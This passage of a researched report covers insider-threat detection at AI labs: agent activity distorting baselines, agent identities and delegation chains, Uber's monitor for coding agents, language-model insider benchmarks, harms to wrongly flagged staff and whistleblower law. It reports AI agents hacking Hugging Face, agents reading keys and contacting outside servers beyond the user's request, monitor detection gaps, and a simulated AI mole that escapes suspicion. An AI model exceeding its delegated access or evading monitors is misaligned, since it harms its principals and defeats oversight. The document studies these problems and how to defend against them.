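The engineer in the earlier example reads 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the engineer asks an agent to find the cause of a bug, and it searches another 2,000 files in ten minutes. The account's z-score for that day is 2,000 / 15, or about 133, and the lab gets a false alarm.

The later effect is worse. If the engineer uses the agent every second working day, the daily count alternates between 40 and 2,040. The average becomes 1,040 and the standard deviation about 1,000. A day with 400 files, which scored 24 against the engineer's own habits, now scores −0.6. Because the account's baseline now includes days with thousands of files, a thief who uses it to read a few hundred appears less active than usual.

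Agents also work at night, because people start long tasks before they go home. Cain and Beadles got most of their detector's accuracy from recording whether anything happened in each hour, but that record provides little information about an account that is active every hour. Dana's 3:10 a.m. sign-in would still be unusual for its location, but no longer for its time.

Agents also differ from people in what they open. Google's Facade relies on people opening roughly what their close colleagues open. An agent searching for an answer may open any document that matches its search, including those of teams its user has never met. When a lab moves its agents to a new model, thousands of them may start behaving differently on the same day.

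Detectors could allow for all this if the logs showed which actions were the agent's, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that systems often log an agent's request exactly like one its user made directly. The lab may then blame an employee for an agent's mistake, or be unable to prove that an employee gave the instruction. Agents can also cause a break-in themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

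### Separate identities for agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues against running agents under service accounts, which labs use for other programs, because these accounts tend to have long-lived passwords and permissions that nobody reviews. These weaknesses are more dangerous with an agent, because it chooses its actions as it runs, based on material its developer never saw, and can pass work to other agents.

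The proposed alternative gives the agent its own identity, with a credential that expires within minutes. It also gives the agent a delegation, a digital pass that lists the person the agent is working for, the task, the tools it may use, the places it may send data, its budget and an expiry time. The table shows what a lab would see in its logs under each arrangement.

| How the agent signs in | What the log shows | What the log leaves open |
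|---|---|---|
| With Dana's credentials | Dana read the file | Whether Dana or an agent read it |
| Through a shared service account | A research program read the file | Who started the task |
| With its own identity and a delegation | Agent 4417 read the file for Dana, for the task "repair data loader" | Whether Dana had a good reason to start the task |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another way to lose track of the person responsible. Many people may use one agent, such as a department's shared assistant, without the organisation recording who asked for each task. The lab therefore has to log who requested each task, as well as give the agent a lasting identifier and a named owner who answers for its configuration. The identifier can last for years even though the agent's credential expires in minutes.

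The record gets longer when agents hand work to one another. Suppose Dana asks a planning agent to review last month's experiments, and it gives the document search to another agent. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's signed pass names both the user and the agent, and each further agent adds a link to that chain. The storage log can then show that the search agent opened a file for the planning agent, which was working for Dana. *SARC* (2026) warns against keeping only the planning agent's summary of what the others did, because the summary doesn't show who decided what.

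Under the same framework, an agent's authority can't exceed that of anyone above it in the chain, and withdrawing authority at any point removes it from everyone further down. If the copying job in Dana's invented week had drawn its authority from hers, suspending her account would have ended it. A lab also needs a rule for agents that keep working after the person who authorised them signs out, which matters most when an employee resigns with a week of tasks still queued. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations to decide whether such credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval.

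Some designs go further and never give the agent the password to a service, so the agent can't reveal it. An intermediary holds the password, checks each request against what the user approved, carries out the operation, and keeps one set of records of the requests. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys several such systems. The lab has to adapt its servers or put an intermediary in front of them, because a storage server that can handle only usernames will leave the rest of the chain out of its log.

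### A baseline for each task

Once the logs record the task, a detector can compare each run with other runs of the same kind, whoever started them. Suppose agents at a lab make 5,000 bug fixes a month, and a typical fix involves reading a few hundred files in one repository, running some tests and opening no checkpoints. An evaluation run reads terabytes of weights but sends nothing outside the network. The detector would flag a bug fix that opens a checkpoint at any hour, without flagging an evaluation for reading 80 terabytes.

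The volume of agent work ruins a personal baseline, but it helps when the lab compares agent runs on similar tasks. An engineer produces about 20 working days of history a month, whereas the lab would have 5,000 bug fixes to compare. If a new model changes how agents work, a few days of runs may be enough to rebuild the baseline. The limits set when a task is delegated also act as fixed rules. If a task may send data only to the lab's own servers, the network can block an upload anywhere else without calculating how unusual it is.

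Dana's baseline can then be a shorter history of her own behaviour, which leaves out her agents' file reads and records what she asks them to do, how often and in whose projects.

The method depends on accurate task labels. As with the "eval" exclusion, the service that launches the agent should assign the label, because a thief could pick one that permits a wide range of behaviour. Some research fits no narrow category. An agent asked to find out why a training run went wrong could reasonably access code, logs, data and weights, so almost any behaviour would look normal. Like other baselines, this one will miss an insider whose theft looks like an ordinary evaluation.

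### What analysts found in Uber's alerts

Agents produce far too many records for people to read. Anthropic says that a monitor screens every action by agents on its platform before it happens, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Even if every block was a mistake, the false positive rate was about 0.002 per cent, but that rate doesn't show how many harmful decisions the monitor missed.

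A separate system checks the records afterwards and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week to another round of automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people examine about one in every one or two million. At half an hour each, 50 cases would take 25 hours, well within one analyst's alert budget, so detection depends almost entirely on how well the software selects them.

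The best published evidence on such choices comes from Uber, the ride-hailing company. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agentic detection and response that Uber had run for more than ten months on employees' MacBooks. The system covered more than 7,200 computers and processed over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Most of the research team worked at Uber, and they were reporting on their own system.

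Once an hour, a program on each laptop reads the session files of three coding tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code). It collects the user's request, the agent's recorded reasoning, the tools the agent used and the results. Ordinary security software would record only that a program had written a file or contacted a server. With the request as well, a detector can check whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for. For example, it could flag an agent that read the laptop's login keys and contacted an outside server when the employee had asked only for a summary of a work ticket.

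The detector uses language models in two tiers. In tier 1, a model quickly screens every session and sends anything doubtful to tier 2. There, a more capable model investigates, and can look up the source code of the tools the agent used, descriptions of known attacks and the company's security policies. Sessions that still looked suspicious went to human analysts, who sorted them as follows.

| Analysts' verdict | Share of alerts | Main cause |
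|---|---|---|
| True and harmful | 34 per cent | Passwords, keys and other credentials exposed |
| True but harmless | 17 per cent | Uber's own security staff testing its defences |
| False | 49 per cent | Complex sessions, such as analysis of large codebases with many files |

About a third of the alerts therefore needed action. That is far better than the 4 per cent precision of the invented lab's detector at its strictest setting, but the two detectors face different problems. The team says that leaks of credentials and data are relatively common at Uber, while other attacks are exceedingly rare. If a detector reaches 34 per cent precision by finding common accidents, a lab can infer little from that figure about how well it would detect a rare thief.

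The harmless true alerts are like the benign triggers that the analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study complained about, and the Uber team concludes that the system needs to know more about each user's role. The false alerts would be a bigger problem for an AI lab, where long sessions on large codebases are ordinary work. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts, so the burden on analysts is hard to judge. If 1 per cent of 10,000 daily sessions led to an alert, analysts would get 49 false alerts a day, compared with about five if 0.1 per cent did.

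Li and colleagues also tested the detector on 302 staged tasks, 42 of them malicious. It caught 28 of the 42 and wrongly flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks, while three rival systems wrongly flagged between 30 and 40. This doesn't conflict with the 49 per cent of false alerts at Uber. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of getting no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks is

(1 − f)^260

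which is still 5 per cent when f is 1.15 per cent. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 115 false alarms daily. A perfect score on 260 tasks can't rule this out.

The detector caught only one of five tasks in which an attacker abused permissions to reach data beyond a legitimate purpose, the category most like insider theft. Five tasks are too few to give a reliable rate. When the team removed tier 1 and sent everything to tier 2, recall rose from 67 to 81 per cent. The change also produced two false alarms and raised the cost by 29 per cent. Tier 1 was meant to pass on anything suspicious, but it had been discarding attacks that the slower tier 2 model could recognise.

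Speed is a bigger obstacle than cost. At the test's average of 2.4 cents a task, checking 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240. But with hourly collection, a terabyte could leave at 1 gigabyte per second before the detector had any record of it. Uber had this problem with credentials, which had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. It added a filter that looks for fixed patterns in users' requests and blocks matching requests before they reach the agent. Of the 212 credentials this filter flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2 per cent. The filter uses no language model, and its precision figure does not cover the alerts that analysts reviewed.

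### Language models as judges of employees

ADR's models mostly judge whether an agent did what its user wanted. Judging whether an employee is stealing requires a model to connect events over weeks and consider innocent explanations. The *OrgForge-IT* benchmark, which the independent researcher Jeffrey Flynt published in March 2026, tests ten language models on this task. Over 51 days, its simulated company produces 2,904 records, 106 of which belong to three insiders. One carelessly publishes a password, one is disgruntled and snoops in other departments' files, and one, called Jax, steals data.

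Each model first reads records from before anyone misbehaves, so anyone it flags at this stage is innocent. It then reads the later records a week at a time and picks out people with at least two warning signs. Finally, it reviews all the data on each of those people, including their chat messages, and gives a verdict. The main scores cover only the disgruntled insider and Jax, because the careless insider shows only one warning sign. A separate scan for passwords handles cases like that.

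The benchmark scores the verdicts by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two of the models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, each identified both insiders and wrongly accused one other person. Each had a recall of 1 and a precision of two-thirds, which gives an F1 of 0.80 (a perfect detector scores 1). The table shows how differently they reached that score.

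| | DeepSeek v3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent staff flagged before any misconduct | 1 of 48 (2.1 per cent) | 39 of 48 (81.3 per cent) |
| People sent to the final stage | 3 | 41 |
| F1 for choosing whom to send | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Innocent people accused in the final verdicts | 1 | 1 |
| F1 for the final verdicts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The final F1 doesn't count the 38 innocent people whom Llama 3.3 70B investigated and then cleared. In a lab of 3,000 people, the same rates would put about 60 innocent employees under suspicion with one model and about 2,400 with the other. If human analysts did the last stage, the second model would save them almost no work. A lab comparing products therefore has to ask how many people each one flags at every stage, as well as how it scores at the end.

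F1 also falls when thieves are rare, because it includes precision. Suppose a lab of 3,000 people had two thieves, and a model caught both but accused one in every 48 innocent people, as these models did in their verdicts. It would accuse about 62 innocent people, so its precision would be 3 per cent. Its F1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.06, although it would be no worse at judging any individual.

That calculation probably overstates the number of accusations, because a colleague had targeted the innocent person in the test. Jax had phoned Chris and tricked him into giving access to his account. Seventeen minutes later, someone signed in as Chris from an unfamiliar Mac on a home internet connection. Chris normally used an iPhone and a different kind of identity check, and he was working as usual that day from the company's network. All ten models linked the call to the sign-in, but eight still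 classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. Only Devstral 2 123B and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared him, because the two sets of sign-ins couldn't plausibly come from one person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted his normal sign-ins and still called him suspicious.

This kind of mistake is harmful to a lab. All eight models identified the right account, so suspending it would have shut Jax out. But an analyst who believed the verdict on Chris might not have phoned him, and a short call would have explained the sign-in.

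The test was probably easier than real work. Flynt's simulation labels some of the connections an investigator would have to find. The record of the sign-in to Chris's account shows that a phone call came before it. The record of Jax moving stolen files to a cloud folder includes the day he began collecting them. Suspicious sign-ins have a field indicating that no related activity should follow. Real logs contain no such hints, so it isn't surprising that all ten models found the call and reconstructed the theft. The ordinary employees are simulated too, as in the CERT data.

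The test also used only one simulated company, with two insiders in the main scores and 48 innocent staff, so each innocent person flagged adds 2.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. When Flynt reworded the instructions to Claude Haiku 4.5, it wrongly flagged two people in the quiet period instead of one. Without a fixed list to choose from, the models also made up their own names for behaviours, 23 in Haiku's case. The names were mostly accurate, but software that expects a standard label would not recognise them. The Uber team guards against such changes by fixing the version of each model and its instructions, and by repeating its tests before updating either.

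## What does monitoring cost the people who are watched?

Eight of the ten language models in Flynt's benchmark cast suspicion on Chris, a simulated innocent employee whose account a thief had used. A lab that scores its staff for unusual behaviour will also flag real people by mistake. The hypothetical lab of 3,000 users had 110 false alarms a year at its strictest setting. If these were spread evenly across the staff, the detector would wrongly flag about one employee in 27 each year, and one in six over five years.

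Monitoring is unlikely to burden everyone equally. The same people tended to stay near the top of Facade's list from day to day, so someone with an unusual job may be reviewed repeatedly.

### What happens to a flagged employee

Most people a detector flags never find out. An analyst reads their logs, perhaps asks a manager about their projects, and closes the case. Even then, a stranger has looked through a record of when they work, what they search for and whom they write to, and the manager knows the security team asked about them.

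If the logs don't settle the matter, the company may continue the inquiry in secret to avoid warning the employee. Google's interview with Linwei Ding warned him and left him time to download the files. But an innocent employee who doesn't know about the inquiry can't give the explanation that would end it.

Suspending the account does more visible harm, because colleagues will notice and wonder why. The lab can restore access in minutes once it finds its mistake, but a manager may still remember the episode when deciding on a promotion. The employee may also have trouble answering the suspicion if the analyst, like the staff Moosmann and colleagues tested, can't give a correct reason for it.

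Ordinary changes in a person's life can set all this off, because a baseline records only that a habit has changed.

| Change | What the logs show | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Weeks of silence, then work at odd hours | Someone else using a dormant account |
| New role | Many unfamiliar documents in a few days | Collecting files to steal |
| Notice of resignation | Old projects reopened to write handover notes | Copying on the way out |
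| Family emergency abroad | Sign-ins from a new country at night | A stolen password |
| Worry about a safety problem | Another team's incident reports, then messages to outsiders | A leak |

The best explanation for an employee's unusual behaviour is often private. An analyst who sees a medical record can close the case quickly, but the employee then loses privacy because the software made a mistake. A lab can avoid this by letting the analyst ask the personnel department only whether it knows of a reason for a change in behaviour on certain dates, and having the department answer yes or no.

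Resignations are easier to handle fairly. If the lab checks the recent transfers of everyone who leaves, being checked doesn't mean that a person is under suspicion.

### Why nationality is a poor signal

A user's nationality can be much weaker evidence of theft than an alert from a strict detector, though a lab might be tempted to watch the citizens of some states more closely because those states try to steal AI technology. Suppose 600 of a lab's 3,000 users hold the passport of one such state, and the lab believes there is a 60 per cent chance that its next thief will be one of them. They make up 20 per cent of the users, so holding that passport multiplies the odds that someone is the thief by 60 / 20, or 3. An alert from the lab's strictest detector multiplies the odds by 5,000.

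If the lab lowered the alert threshold for these 600 people only, so that recall for them rose from 50 to 70 per cent, their false alarms would rise from 22 a year to about 150, over 60 per cent of the lab's total. The lab's overall chance of flagging a malicious day would rise from 50 to 62 per cent, but that gain depends on the guess that there is a 60 per cent chance the thief belongs to this group. If members of the group were no more likely than other staff to be the thief, overall recall would rise only to 54 per cent. In either case, the innocent members of the group would face seven times as many inquiries. Closer scrutiny would also uncover more of their minor rule-breaking, which could make the guess look right.

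US law generally forbids employers from treating staff worse because of their national origin. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which targeted Chinese economic espionage from 2018 to 2022, is a discouraging example. Prosecutors dropped several cases against academics, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and the department ended the programme after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. Officials denied that bias had driven the cases.

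Leaving nationality out of the data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a detector can still infer it from flights home, sign-ins from abroad or messages in a foreign language. A lab can check for this by comparing false alarm rates between groups.

A company can still discuss the threat from a particular state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo in 2023 warning that China could infiltrate the company, and later shared it with board members. By his account, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department called the worry racist and gave him an official warning. A plan to protect model weights from a state's spies need not treat that state's citizens as suspects. The searches that prosecutors attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan, for instance, would have been odd for an engineer of any nationality.

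### When colleagues decide whom to suspect

Labs also ask staff to report worrying behaviour, and RAND recommends training them to do it. The US Department of Defense has measured how often someone noticed a warning sign before an arrest, but it counted only guilty people, so we can't tell from its finding how many innocent people had also worried their colleagues.

*HBEE* (Ferrel, May 2026) examined this question in a simulated company with no human participants. All 100 "employees" were copies of one language model, GLM-4 Flash, each with a name, a role and a temperament. In each of 100 rounds, every agent read recent messages in the chat channels open to its role, posted one of its own, and could name a colleague it suspected.

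In four of the five versions of the simulation, one agent was a mole instructed to take information out secretly. The fifth version had no mole. Half of the moles were also told to be cautious and unremarkable. In half of the versions with a mole, the agents could see one another's suspicions. Ferrel wrote down his predictions, then ran each version 20 times.

Colleagues suspected the mole less than a randomly chosen innocent agent, the opposite of what he had predicted. By round 60, no colleagues suspected the median mole, and two suspected the median innocent agent. Across all 800 pairings of 40 moles with 20 innocent agents, the mole was the more suspected in about 15 per cent, counting ties as half.

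The innocent agents in this comparison came from the runs without a mole, so every suspicion about them was false. Some agents in the company of language models still came under suspicion in those runs, which is the most useful result for anyone thinking about harm to innocent staff.

Ferrel claims more broadly that pooling colleagues' suspicions backfires against a careful insider, but his comparison doesn't test this. All 60 agents came from runs in which colleagues couldn't see one another's suspicions, so no suspicions were pooled. Only half of the moles were told to be careful, and the innocent agents worked in different simulated companies from the moles. A fairer test would compare each mole with innocent colleagues in the same run.

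The simulation also failed Ferrel's own test of realism. On a scale where 0 means everyone communicates equally and values near 1 mean a few people do nearly all the communicating, HBEE scored 0.21 and the real emails from Enron scored 0.73. He therefore claims nothing about real organisations. Still, a lab has little reason to treat one colleague's suspicion as confirmation of another's, especially if the two have talked.

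### Staff who wanted more security

Some employees think their companies watch too little. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story carried by NDTV, that staff had complained about security to the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to the story, some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Three of the five said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

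OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. On 2 November, the day before the Reuters story appeared, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" that would bring in outside researchers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports.

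The argument against tighter controls is mainly about speed. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, was describing the companies' priorities when he wrote that AI leaders under such competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Extra security could also delay product plans and complicate the stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing.

These small delays can add up. If new controls take 15 minutes a day from each of 3,000 people in requests and waiting, the lab loses 750 hours a day, the work of about 94 people. Behavioural monitoring takes no time from most staff, which helps to explain its appeal to a company that wants to stay open, but it places a heavy burden on the few people it wrongly flags.

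### Searching for leakers at OpenAI

A search for a leaker differs from ordinary monitoring because it starts with a known leak and works back to a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes one such search method. When a news article about internal matters appears, OpenAI's security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool finds files and channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. The February 2026 article is based on a report in The Information, which relied on one unnamed person. It's unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone.

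Such a search produces a list of people who could have known something. If an article contains three secrets and 40 employees had access to all of them, at most a few of the 40 leaked them. Perhaps none did, because the source may have heard the secrets in a conversation. People who work across teams, as many safety researchers do, would appear on such lists more often. So would employees who had objected to the project in writing, because their objections would contain the same details as the article.

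OpenAI began a leak inquiry after The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that the company's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, security staff called in several people, including safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI fired all three at simultaneous meetings.

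All three had worked to keep models' reasoning visible to human monitors. Balesni had sent colleagues a link to Greenblatt's proposal on the subject in a Slack channel with two dozen members. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared. Korbak was on the team OpenAI assigned to work with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt was helping METR. Korbak says in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a guard took his badge and walked him out, and that nobody gave him details or anything in writing. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any.

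OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had fired three safety researchers. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Eight days later, in a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It also said it does not fire people for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was not more specific.

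Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI caught people breaking important rules or made a serious mistake. Disappearing messages are weak evidence on their own. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 90 per cent of leakers used them but so did half of everyone else, finding them would less than double the odds of guilt. OpenAI's stronger point is that Signal wasn't an approved channel. A company can't check what employees told an outsider if the messages have gone. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

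Wang's account is different. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang is right, she looked suspicious because nobody had removed an old permission.

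Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but the risk is real for security as well as safety, because a lab relies on staff to report problems its logs miss. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom. Their letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), says two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack.

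### Theft or whistleblowing?

An employee who gathers evidence of a danger may open other teams' files, save copies at night and contact someone outside the company, just as a thief might. To tell them apart, the lab has to know what the person took and who received it, which a detector usually can't infer from the amount or timing of the activity.

Legal protection depends most on who receives the disclosure. A US federal statute protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53 has its own whistleblower protections, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to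 the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53.

Journalists and independent safety organisations aren't on that list, so sharing secrets with Greenblatt, if it happened, would probably have fallen outside SB 53's protection. Complaints to executives and board members about models that hide their reasoning could be protected, depending on how specific and serious the danger was. If they were, firing someone because of them would be illegal even if the person had also broken a messaging rule. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for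 independent reasons, which will be harder if it gave its reasons only verbally.

The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The company has to update the reporting employee every month and share summaries with its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Luskin criticises the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) but welcomes the requirement for a secure channel.

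Behavioural monitoring can reveal who filed an anonymous report. If the reporting form sits on the company's network, the logs may show who opened it at 4:12 p.m., a minute before the report arrived. A lab can avoid this by hosting the form outside its network, or by keeping the form's records from the security team and from any software that scores staff.

Clear rules about outside contacts would remove many of the doubtful cases. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's in October, it told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. Employees can follow that rule, and investigators can check whether someone broke it. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors permit staff discussions, but thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one assessor, Apollo Research, can publish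 what it learns from those discussions only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and these restrictions reflect that worry. During a pilot at OpenAI in the summer, evaluators had company escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

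### Limits in European and Californian law

Under European data protection law (the GDPR), a lab that monitors staff in Dublin or Paris on the basis of its "legitimate interests" has to show that the purpose is genuine, that the monitoring is necessary for it, and that the employees' interests and rights don't outweigh the lab's. Logging every read of the weights should pass easily, since the files are extremely valuable and the log reveals little about anyone's private life. Reading everyone's messages in case one contains a leak is much harder to justify, because the lab could start with the few people who had access to the leaked facts. Asking for consent seldom solves the problem, because a worker who fears dismissal can't freely refuse to unlock a phone.

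The European Court of Human Rights has made a similar distinction. In 2017 it ruled for a Romanian engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. It criticised the national courts for failing to check whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. But in 2019 it accepted ten days of hidden filming at a Spanish supermarket where the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. A lab could use these cases to argue for secretly investigating a specific suspicion, but they give much less support to secretly monitoring everybody.

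The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect a person. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a decision to suspend someone may still count as automated if an analyst approves every suspension the software recommends.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. A detector that builds a profile of each employee seems to fall into this category, although a supplier might argue that its purpose is network security. The duties for this category apply from December 2027, after a delay agreed in 2026. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, assign trained people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months.

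California also moved in 2026 to ban employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. Such a ban would stop a detector's score from leading straight to a dismissal, but it would do little for an employee fired by a manager who looked at the score only briefly. It also wouldn't have affected the OpenAI dismissals if they followed an investigation by the company's staff, as OpenAI says.

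### Safeguards for staff

Labs can reduce the harm without telling thieves how the detector works. They can tell all staff which systems they log, how long they keep the records and who may read them, while keeping the thresholds secret. A software vendor or lab can also hide names at first, so an analyst reviews "user 2,114" and learns the person's name only if the logs don't explain the alert. The analyst will sometimes guess who it is, especially in a small team, but most false alarms would end without anyone connecting them to a person.

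Before the lab reads someone's messages or suspends their account, a second reviewer should check the evidence and any innocent explanation. The analyst should write down the reasons for the search, which records it covers and when it will end. These limits keep an inquiry into stolen weights from turning into a search for union organisers or critics of the company. If the case involves a safety complaint, a lawyer or an outside reviewer should handle it, because the managers may have an interest in the outcome.

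If weights are already leaving the network, the lab can block the transfer first and review it afterwards, because a blocked transfer harms the employee much less than an accusation does.

Anyone who faces suspension or dismissal needs a written account of the alleged conduct and a chance to respond to it in front of someone outside the security team. The lab may have to withhold a source or delay telling the person while files are still at risk, but it can usually state which rule they broke and when. If the lab finds the alert was wrong, it should tell everyone it told about the suspicion and correct the record, so that the old alert doesn't count against the person the next time the detector flags them.
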